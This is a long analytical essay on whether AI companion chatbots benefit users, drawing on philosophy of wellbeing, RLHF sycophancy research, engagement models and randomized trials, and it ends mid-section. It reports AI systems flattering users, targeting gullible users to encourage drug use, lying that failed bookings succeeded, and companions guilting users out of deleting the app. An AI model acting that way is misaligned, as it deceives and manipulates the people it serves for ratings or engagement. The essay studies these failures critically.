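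Surveys seem to support him, but some people may refuse the machine for reasons other than his. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original case to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine ignored the rules of the story, for instance by worrying that it might break down. Others may simply have preferred the life they already had. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 whether they would leave if they learned that they had been in a machine all along. In one version, only 3 out of 24 chose reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias, the tendency to favour what we are used to, may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

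The reversed case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved only twenty-four people, the reality they could leave for was worse than the simulation, and leaving meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine. A small majority, 55%, thought the stranger should choose the machine, and Weijers concluded that this version does little to refute or support hedonism. The philosopher Roger Crisp's version avoids the problem more neatly, because nobody has to switch lives. He describes two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in a machine, and asks which is better. Many people still pick the real one, perhaps partly because only that life helps anyone else. So the experience machine hasn't refuted hedonism, but hedonists still need to explain why many people prefer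 the real life.

Using Ruth's app is very different from spending a lifetime in a tank. She knows she is talking to software, she does it for 45 minutes, and Nozick said such pleasures could be quite acceptable in limited doses. The comparison fits better when her pleasure depends on something false, such as being told she is coping when she isn't.

Status quo bias applies more directly to Ruth. Asking her after a year whether she would give up the app is a bit like asking De Brigard's subjects whether they would leave the machine. People who have never used a companion may be biased the other way. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes public discussion as generally treating bonds with AI as a symptom or cause of isolation, while communities of users often see them as good for their mental health and an addition to their social lives. Each group is judging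 partly by the life it is used to, so neither group's confidence should count for much.

### Getting what one wants

On a desire theory, a person benefits when what she wants actually happens, even if she feels nothing. Ruth wants to be coping. When the chatbot tells her that she is, she feels satisfied, but her desire is fulfilled only if she really is coping.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. The simplest answer is whatever the person wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this answer with the example of an angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head because at that moment he wants to punish her, but he would plainly be better off putting it down. In Ruth's milder case, she wants at midnight to keep talking until one, even though she has a meeting at eight.

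So most desire theorists look at the whole life. They can add up all the desires that come true over a lifetime, giving more weight to stronger ones, or count only what Parfit calls *global* desires, which concern a large part of one's life or all of it. Ruth's global desires might include having people in her new city who would notice if she fell ill. Survey questions about life satisfaction come closest to the global version of the theory. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, argues that life satisfaction theories of wellbeing are global desire theories.

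Other desire theorists ask what the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. Ruth may know just as little about the Thursdays she turns down, having gone only once, in her first week. But a fully informed person can still want something that others wouldn't approve of. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers think counting grass would be best for her, and they would have to say that the chatbot was best for a fully informed Ruth who still preferred it to everyone she knew.

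### Desires that the product created

A company can satisfy more of its customers' desires by giving them new ones. An example from Parfit shows why this may not do them any good. Suppose he injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. He will give you all the supplies you need. The injection itself isn't pleasant. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted, mainly because you have to carry the drug around.

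If we add up fulfilled desires, Parfit makes your life much better by addicting you. You have a very strong desire fulfilled every morning for life, and only your weaker wish not to be an addict counts against this. This seems absurd, and Parfit concludes that only global desires should count. You already took the morning cravings into account when you decided that you would rather not have them, so fulfilling them every day doesn't outweigh that decision.

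In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood doubts that Parfit's addiction example works. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants something, knows she is getting it, still wants it as she gets it, and feels no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant after all, what Parfit does in the example is roughly like introducing a friend to morning coffee, which most people would consider kind. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" suggests distress and serious trouble, both of which the example rules out.

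This objection helps Ruth's app a good deal, because she enjoys her evenings. If the app gave her both a new desire and a new pleasure, it is more like coffee than like Parfit's drug. But the drug story still shows that we can't count the strength of her craving as a benefit on top of the pleasure. If an update made her want the talks twice as much and enjoy them no more, her usage would rise and she would be no better off. (Wanting and liking can separate in this way, and researchers can measure them separately.)

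Some products seem to create a need and then relieve it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that told them they were needed, called the bond irreplaceable, and made their love depend on how much the user put in. Users felt pressure to reassure the companion and to stay or come back. Someone who logs in at lunch out of guilt, and feels better once the companion seems happier, has satisfied a strong desire, but her lunch would have been fine if she hadn't been made to feel guilty.

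### Goods on a list

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent, and his examples of objective bads include being deceived or manipulated. Some philosophers, called perfectionists, explain such lists by saying that these goods perfect human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats perfectionism as one way of explaining what belongs on the list, but *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, treats it as a fourth family of theories, centred on virtue.

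Knox and colleagues also worked from a list when looking for ways AI companions might hurt people. The list includes suffering, which a hedonist would also count as a harm, along with lost autonomy, worse relationships with other people, and less contact with the physical world. If Ruth's friendships weaken, an objective-list theorist can count the loss even if she is cheerful and has stopped wanting friends.

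The usual complaint is that this is elitist, because it seems high-handed to tell Ruth that friendship is good for her if she neither wants nor enjoys it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits her only if she enjoys or wants it. That makes the theory easier to accept, but it weakens the theory's implications for a contented user without friends, the case where it differs most from the other theories.

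The table applies the theories to two versions of Ruth from the first section. In one, the app replaces television, and in the other it replaces calls to her sister that would have made her days less lonely. In both, she wants close relationships in her life as a whole, though at midnight she would usually rather open the app.

| Theory | App replaces television | App replaces her sister |
|---|---|---|
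| Hedonism | Better: her evenings are more pleasant | Worse, if lonelier days outweigh pleasanter nights |
| Present desires | Better: she is doing what she wants | Better at midnight, though perhaps not at breakfast |
| Whole-life desires | About the same, or slightly better if she wanted someone to confide in | Worse: she has less of the closeness she wants |
| Informed desires | Better, if she would still choose it knowing how both years turn out | Worse, if she would then choose the calls |
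| Objective list | About the same: she loses no friendship or knowledge | Worse, even if she doesn't mind |

The verdicts vary more with what Ruth would otherwise do with her evenings (the columns) than with the theory of wellbeing (the rows). We can therefore learn a lot about whether the app is good for her by finding out what she would do without it, even if we haven't settled what wellbeing is. The theories give different verdicts mainly when someone's desires have changed, for example if Ruth no longer missed her sister.

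Satisfaction now and a life that goes well also require different measurements, which may not agree. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users of conversational AI into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Closer bonds were strongly associated with users feeling that their need for closeness was met, but loneliness differed only weakly between groups. The data don't show why. AI might meet a need for closeness without affecting loneliness, or lonelier people might form the closest bonds and then become less lonely, ending up about the same as everyone else. Either way, a company that asked users only about closeness would get a more flattering result than one that also asked about loneliness.

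### Desires that change with use

People sometimes disapprove of their own desires. In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have or act on. He described an unwilling addict who wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. Knox and colleagues apply the distinction to product design. In their example, a system that hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only her first-order desire. If Ruth has said that she wants to stop at eleven, a companion that starts an interesting new topic at 10:58 does something similar.

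Parfit shows that we can't ignore a desire just because the person would rather not have it. Someone in great pain has a strong desire for it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be suffering. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that her pain isn't bad for her. Second-order desires can also be misguided. Heathwood mentions a person whose severe religious upbringing left her with a preference against innocent pleasures. Ruth may wish she didn't want the app only because she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her.

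Desires can also shrink to fit what people can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's desire changes "behind his back", in Elster's phrase, unlike that of a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately trains herself to want less. If wellbeing were just fulfilled desire, we could make the fox better off either by lowering the grapes or by letting him stop wanting them. And if people adapted to everything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so this view of wellbeing couldn't tell us what to do.

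Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* gives a more serious example. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also just part of women's lot. After leaving him, she developed firm views about her bodily integrity and helped other battered women go to the police. Nussbaum concludes that some preferences are a bad basis for policy. Vasanti may never have preferred being beaten and may have been making the best of terrible options, as seems true in many such cases. On either reading, we can infer very little about what was good for her from the fact that she stayed.

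Ruth's situation differs from both because she can phone her sister. If her desire for company fades, the more likely cause is that the app has changed what she is used to. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests how this might happen. Some participants described relationships in which they could focus almost entirely on their own needs, and the paper proposes that repeated exposure could make the give-and-take of human relationships feel like a burden. The interviews make this plausible but can't show that it happened, because people who already found other people tiring may have liked AI partners best.

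Suppose it did happen to Ruth. She wanted friends when she installed the app, and a year later she is content without them. She is glad, though her earlier self would have been dismayed. Parfit discusses a gentler version, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and won't regret his choice either way. His gladness at home wouldn't show that staying in was better, because he would have been glad at the party too. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad at the party and very glad at home, staying home is better. Likewise, we need to compare how happy Ruth is now with how happy she would have been with the friends.

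Heathwood applies the same approach to a case in which a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. More of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed, so he accepts that you would be better off. Most people will dislike this conclusion, and Heathwood himself would refuse the offer, which he doesn't think is irrational. Someone who rejects the conclusion could instead judge the new life by the desires you have now. But then a person who has never wanted to try an unfamiliar cuisine couldn't benefit from trying it, even if she would love it.

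In deciding whether Ruth's earlier or later preferences should count for more, it seems more useful to ask how they changed than which came first. University and parenthood also change what people want, and we don't usually dismiss a 40-year-old's tastes because she didn't share them at 18. If Ruth tried the Thursdays for two months, found them dull, and decided that she was more solitary than she had thought, her later judgement is better informed than her earlier one. But it may not be better informed if she can't say why she stopped ringing her sister.

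### When an adult says yes

Suppose Ruth reads everything above, gives up the app for a month, rings her sister more often, and then reinstalls it. She knows it is software and that the company may change it. She says it helps her sleep, she likes it, and she has had enough of people trying to improve her.

There is a lot to be said for leaving her alone. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force an adult to do anything. She usually knows her circumstances better than the people who want to help, and choosing her own life gives it a value it would lack if they chose for her. Even an objective-list theorist can agree, since autonomy may be on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone could hold a very demanding view of what makes a life good and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interference with people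 for their own good. We let adults run ultramarathons, drink alone and marry unsuitable partners, so it would be odd to stop them from using a chatbot.

Critics also tend to compare AI companions with good friendships, which many users don't have. Without an app, a housebound man who has outlived his relatives would go back to watching television. Someone else's only human company may be a brother who shouts. Nozick set aside comparisons with dire alternatives, such as a life of torture, because he meant his experience machine to test whether anything besides experience matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it seems reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression to want to plug in. If so, it is probably reasonable for a lonely man to talk to an app after dinner.

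People who use AI companions may not need pity or rescue. In a survey of 404 regular users reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* notes that some research links low social connection to the use of social AI, while other work finds little or no direct link.

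This is a strong case against taking the app away from Ruth, but a weaker one for believing that the app is good for her, because people can have the right to do things that are bad for them. Her endorsement is good evidence that the app is good for her, probably better than a stranger's opinion, but certain facts would undermine it.

One is a false belief that the endorsement depends on. Mill himself allowed that we may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. We can check whether Ruth's endorsement depends on a belief by asking whether she would change her mind if she learned the truth. Users' endorsement may often not depend on whether they believe the AI has a mind, since Sahandi and Banks found deep companionship among people who didn't think it had one. Ruth's endorsement clearly does depend on her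 belief that she is coping, since she might think quite differently about a year of reassurance if her doctor told her that she had been depressed since March.

Manipulation undermines endorsement too. If Ruth says she wants to keep the app because it would be heartbroken without her, and it has been telling her so every night, her answer mostly reflects how well the messages work. Ordinary support doesn't undermine endorsement in this way, even when it changes what she wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building people's confidence to act for themselves, while companions might limit it by creating emotional dependence. If an app gave Ruth the confidence to go out on Thursdays, it would have influenced her a great deal, but she could learn exactly how it did so and still be pleased.

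A lack of alternatives undermines only part of an endorsement. We should believe the housebound man when he says that he is better off with his companion than without it. But he has told us only how the app compares with being alone. A council that cites his contentment as proof that he doesn't need visitors is making the same mistake as someone who took Vasanti's years in her marriage as approval of it. The council could send him a visitor to find out how the app compares with one.

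Many objections to AI companions don't undermine a user's endorsement of them. Ruth can endorse using the app even if her friends find it sad and the company makes money from it. She would miss it if it disappeared, but she would miss her sister too. Some better life is open to her, but that is true of nearly everyone, and she may know about it and not want it.

A developer can respect Ruth's choice without keeping every feature she has chosen to live with. She wanted the companion and put up with the guilt, so the company can delete the messages about heartbreak without overriding any decision of hers. But if it makes the companion urge her to ring her sister every night, it has started to steer her for her own good, and she should be able to switch that off.

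## How training on immediate approval can work against the user

A chatbot can learn to tell Ruth she is coping when she isn't, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Developers train chatbots partly on how people react to individual replies. If people slightly prefer pleasant replies, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot, regardless of how those replies affect the user later.

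### How ratings become habits

Suppose Ruth writes one night in February that she cried at work again but is basically fine. One possible reply agrees that she is doing well, considering what she has been through. Another is just as kind, but points out that this has gone on for two months and suggests seeing a doctor. A language model could produce either. Developers make one more likely than the other in roughly these steps:

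1. The model writes several replies to the same message, and a person picks the best one. Users can also press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies they get.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can give any reply a score.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
4. They repeat this over a very large number of messages.

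If people usually pick the first reply, the chatbot will learn to write more replies like it. Ruth may put off seeing the doctor until June as a result, but the rating was given in February and nobody revises it. It may come from a paid rater who will never learn what happened to her. Even a user who rates her own conversations may approve of them more after the first session than a few weeks later.

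Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a chatbot more sycophantic, which they define as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If developers optimise gently, sycophancy rises when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. If they optimise hard, the highest scores matter most, so a few extremely well-liked agreeing replies can be enough to increase sycophancy.

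Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can lead to a chatbot that almost always agrees. In the standard mathematical version, if raters pick the agreeable reply 60% of the time, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how hard the developers optimise. This assumes that all agreeable replies score the same, and that all corrections do too. A chatbot that agreed with Ruth 20% of the time before training would then agree about 65% of the time at β = 5, and about 94% of the time at β = 10.

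If 60% of raters preferred the correction, the same formula predicts that agreement would instead fall from 20% to under 1% at β = 10. So training on approval does harm only where people approve of the wrong thing. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing replies often scored higher. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This is easier for arithmetic than for a case like Ruth's, because developers have to know which beliefs are false before they can penalise agreement with them.

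Training a chatbot to sound caring may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models gave wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and about 11 points more often when the user had stated a belief. Good doctors are both warm and accurate, so the two probably don't conflict deeply, but developers may have to work to get both.

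An obvious remedy is to ask people for their ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes an easier substitute, in which a simulated user takes a chatbot's advice, sees how it turned out, and only then rates it. This could work well for a chatbot that recommends hotels, since the simulation can include whether the hotel had a pool. For Ruth, the simulation would have to include how a year of nightly reassurance affects someone, which we don't know.

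### When longer use is worth less

Companies also look at what people do, and assume that someone who stays longer is getting more out of the product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this can go wrong even if the company only wants its users to be happy. It compares the company to a well-meaning host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

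They had social media in mind, but the model fits a chatbot if we treat each message and its reply as one item. Ruth has an impulsive side that reacts to the latest reply and a reflective side that thinks about the whole evening. The model has four variables:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange to her reflective side while she still has a reason to be there.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time, such as sleep.
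- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that she still has a reason to go on.
- *p* is the chance that an exchange draws her into another one whether or not she has a reason to go on. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

An evening then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges on average, she gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, she has got what she came for but keeps going on impulse. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

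Expected exchanges = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, her reflective side doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose an exchange takes three minutes, *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the company makes the app harder to stop using and changes nothing else.

| *p* | Exchanges a night | Minutes | Value to Ruth |
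|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 33 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 42 | 1 |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0, because she has quit |

A company that maximises minutes will choose the fourth row, where Ruth talks for 45 minutes and gets nothing out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the company can change only how moreish the product is. If the company makes it slightly too moreish, Ruth quits abruptly, which may baffle people at the company because her usage had been rising.

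Now suppose the company had made the conversations worth continuing for longer, by raising *q* to 14/15 and leaving *p* at 0. Ruth would again talk for 45 minutes a night on average, but the value to her would be 7.5. The company couldn't tell the two apps apart by their average session length.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what draws them in. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The best setting for Ruth is then *p* = 0.5, which gives her 11 exchanges and a value of 6, compared with 5 from an app with no pull. But a company that maximises minutes would keep raising *p* until she was having nearly 19 exchanges a night and again getting no value from them.

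The model favors companies more than it may appear to, because it assumes that Ruth can predict fairly accurately what an evening on the app is worth. She therefore never uses an app that leaves her worse off than having no app, and the most she can lose is the difference between this app and a better one. To model the more serious harm, where she ends up worse off than with no app, we have to add a mistake on her part. For example, she might fail to connect her tiredness at work with the late nights, or value the reassurance because she thinks it is true.

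It also treats *W* as fixed. If Ruth's sister stops calling after a year of unreturned calls, Ruth's evenings without the app get worse. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.5 raises the value of the 45-minute session in the fourth row from 0 to 7.5. The app would seem to have become much more valuable to Ruth, but only because she no longer has her sister's calls.

We can only learn how large *p* is for a real product from data, but simple data would be enough. A company could ask users the next morning whether they wish they had stopped sooner. Or it could randomly offer half of them a reminder at a time they chose in advance, and see whether those people use the app less but value it more.

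### Preferences that the system changes

Ruth's preferences also stay the same throughout Kleinberg's model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later one +100. His total rating would be zero after the second step and positive from the third, so a system that maximises the total converts him, and he is pleased with the result.

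Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would not always prevent this. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded those preferences, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Judging by his preferences at the end is no better, because then converting him would be rewarded in a single step.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, and each either rewarded influence that people may not want or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would consider the action at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. A chatbot that followed this rule with Ruth could hardly encourage her to go out on Thursdays, because some possible version of her would rather have stayed in.

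They also show why optimising for the long term is less safe than it sounds. It helps when the harm eventually shows up in the rating, as when clickbait gets clicks at first but later loses people's trust. This is partly why YouTube explored longer-term measures. But a longer period also gives the system more time to change someone in ways that raise its rating. Training a chatbot on Ruth's satisfaction after a year would discourage false reassurance that she came to resent, but it would also encourage anything that made her content without friends.

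The example's numbers are invented, so it doesn't show how easily a chatbot can change anyone. We also can't use the mathematics to decide which changes are bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with vegetables that Bob dislikes until he has tried them, the numbers can stay the same, but most people would think the system had helped him. As with Ruth's desire for friends, a lot depends on how the change came about.

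Chatbots may be able to change people more easily than video recommendations can, because people care what a companion seems to think of them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *social reward hacking* for this danger in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, the system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, and gets longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings while harming the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Their examples include excessive flattery and Replika companions that tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

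All of this can happen without the system or the company intending it. But we can only call something social reward hacking if we know it harms the user in the long run. When Ruth's chatbot asks how Tuesday's meeting went, the question probably improves the chatbot's ratings. It may also be good for her, but we can't tell whether it is from the conversation alone.

### Learning whom to flatter

An early experiment showed that training on approval can produce behaviour much worse than flattery, and that this behaviour can be limited to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy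 chatbot about something they were tempted to do, such as take drugs. The gullible ones gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, and within a few rounds of training it was doing so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users gullible. The chatbot learned to pick them out from what they revealed about themselves, and encouraged their drug use while giving everyone else sensible advice. We should expect this, because encouraging the 2% raises their ratings and doesn't lower anyone else's, as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart. In a product with a million users, the 2% would be 20,000 people.

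Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a ticket-booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying that failed bookings had gone through. Instead it began to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

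The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed the gullible ones to reward bad behaviour. So the experiment shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many exist or how they rate real chatbots. The models are also old and small by today's standards, and companies don't train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against those values. In data from real users who had left feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential to do this got more thumbs-up than usual. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply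 with more of this potential.

The incentive that Williams and colleagues had to simulate seems to exist in real feedback, but this doesn't show that a company's training has taught a chatbot to target susceptible people. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings may reflect a robust human wish to let someone else decide. People who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and ratings given on the spot don't measure later regret.

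### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a real product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked good on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users can favour agreeable replies. It also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

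Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally gave good results, and a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

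The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version people preferred side by side, and how much they used it. The ratings were also the new training signal, so a model trained on them would likely score well even if it served users worse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the metrics are good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

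In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Bob's case shows that this helps only with costs that users eventually notice and dislike. OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people's preference for sycophancy did not fall when they could choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems.

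OpenAI wrote both accounts of its own mistake, and in the detailed one it calls its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once and gave no figures for their separate effects. Finding out how much the thumbs data mattered would require training the same model without it and comparing the two. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, takes the episode as a sign that such failures are not rare. But one episode can't establish how common they are, and this one was unusually easy to spot. A smaller shift towards telling Ruth that she is coping might have stayed in the product.

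### What the company gets paid for

OpenAI describes an error it wanted to fix, but some critics think makers of companion apps have less reason to fix such problems. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". People come to these apps because they are lonely, but the company earns more as they become more attached, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. The paper mentions companions that sent users locked voice messages, with a note about how intimate it felt to record them, and charged users to listen.

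They accept that a company also gains by offering something people value, and that the paradox doesn't affect every user. They leave out general-purpose assistants, whose makers have different incentives. However, most of the British adults who had used AI for companionship or support had used general-purpose assistants.

How the company charges matters a good deal. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by Ark Invest, an investment firm, that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, mostly from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising. For Ruth's 270 hours a year, that would be about $8 now and $40 with advertising. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra hour she spends. With a flat monthly fee, the company earns nothing from extra hours and pays for the computing behind each reply, so it would be slightly better off if she ended the conversation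 after ten minutes and still renewed.

But people renew for different reasons. Suppose Ruth pays $10 a month for an app. If it helps her make friends and she cancels after six months, the company earns $60. If she stays lonely and keeps it for two years, the company earns $240. The company earns as much from helping her only if she recommends the app to three other people who each subscribe for six months. A subscription rewards a company for helping people when they stay because they are doing well or when they recommend the app to others. It rewards the company for users' dependence when they stay because they feel unable to leave.

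Reputation is another reason to look after users. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery, stopped chatting, and used the AI only for practical tasks. Many thought the company had designed it to flatter them so that they would keep coming back. These reactions give companies a reason to avoid flattery that people notice, but much less reason to worry about effects that are harder to notice, such as Ruth talking to the AI on evenings when she would otherwise have rung her sister.

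Legal liability has a similar gap. If a company may have to pay damages when its chatbot encourages someone to hurt himself, it has a strong reason to prevent that. A transcript can show what the chatbot said, but Ruth would find it much harder to prove that she would have had more friends without the app. The threat of lawsuits could therefore make a product much safer for people in crisis and change very little for her, even though the losses that are hardest to prove may also be the most common.

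Companies could find out whether they depend on customers who become less lonely or on those who don't. They could ask a random sample of new users how lonely they are, ask again six months later, including those who have cancelled, and compare the answers with renewal records. If the users who became less lonely tend to stay or bring in friends, the company benefits financially from helping them. If those users mostly leave, the company has a financial reason not to help, even if its staff want to.

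## Experiments that give people a chatbot or take one away

A company that checked on its users after six months would learn which of them had become less lonely, but not whether the app was the reason. Testing that requires randomly assigning who gets the chatbot. Researchers have done this for periods between 15 minutes and six weeks, and in 2026 a Stanford-led team did the reverse, paying ChatGPT users to go without it. All of these trials were much shorter than the year Ruth has spent talking to her app.

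### Fifteen minutes to a week

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had each participant spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion called Jessie, talking to another participant, watching whatever they liked on YouTube, or sitting alone without any device. Everyone rated their loneliness just before and just after.

Loneliness fell by 0.25 SD among people who talked to Jessie, the chatbot, and by 0.24 SD among those who talked to a person. It fell by 0.11 SD in the YouTube group, but that drop could have been chance. Among people who sat alone, it rose by 0.15 SD. Before a fifth group talked to the chatbot, the researchers told them it was a person. Loneliness fell by 0.30 SD among those who believed this, but only 37% did, and the analysis leaves out the rest.

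These groups were small, with 32 to 58 people in each. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded about half of them, mostly for giving the wrong answer to a question about what they had been asked. They report that the results hold when those people are included. Participants could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they rated their loneliness, chatted for 15 minutes with something described as a companion, and then rated their loneliness again. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues ran a later experiment in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the chatbot still seemed to help.

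Talking to Jessie helped people more than they expected. They predicted that their loneliness score afterwards would be about 44 out of 100, but it was about 34. So people who have never tried a companion may underestimate how pleasant it is, which matters when they judge people who use one.

In a longer experiment, about 400 people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week, while about 400 others only filled in the daily survey. Each day's session took about 20 minutes for the chatbot group and less than a minute and a half for the survey group. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), and if those who left were mainly people who found it dull, the results will make the chatbot look better than it was. As one check, the researchers ran an analysis that included the dropouts.

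The companion reduced loneliness throughout the week, but the reductions didn't accumulate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), which reviewed the evidence two years later, describes the benefit as acute relief that comes with each session and doesn't build from one to the next. Suppose Ruth's loneliness is 40 out of 100 when she opens the app, 33 when she closes it, and 40 again by the following night. She would be right to say every night that the app had made her less lonely, but after a year she would be as lonely as when she started.

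### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a diary

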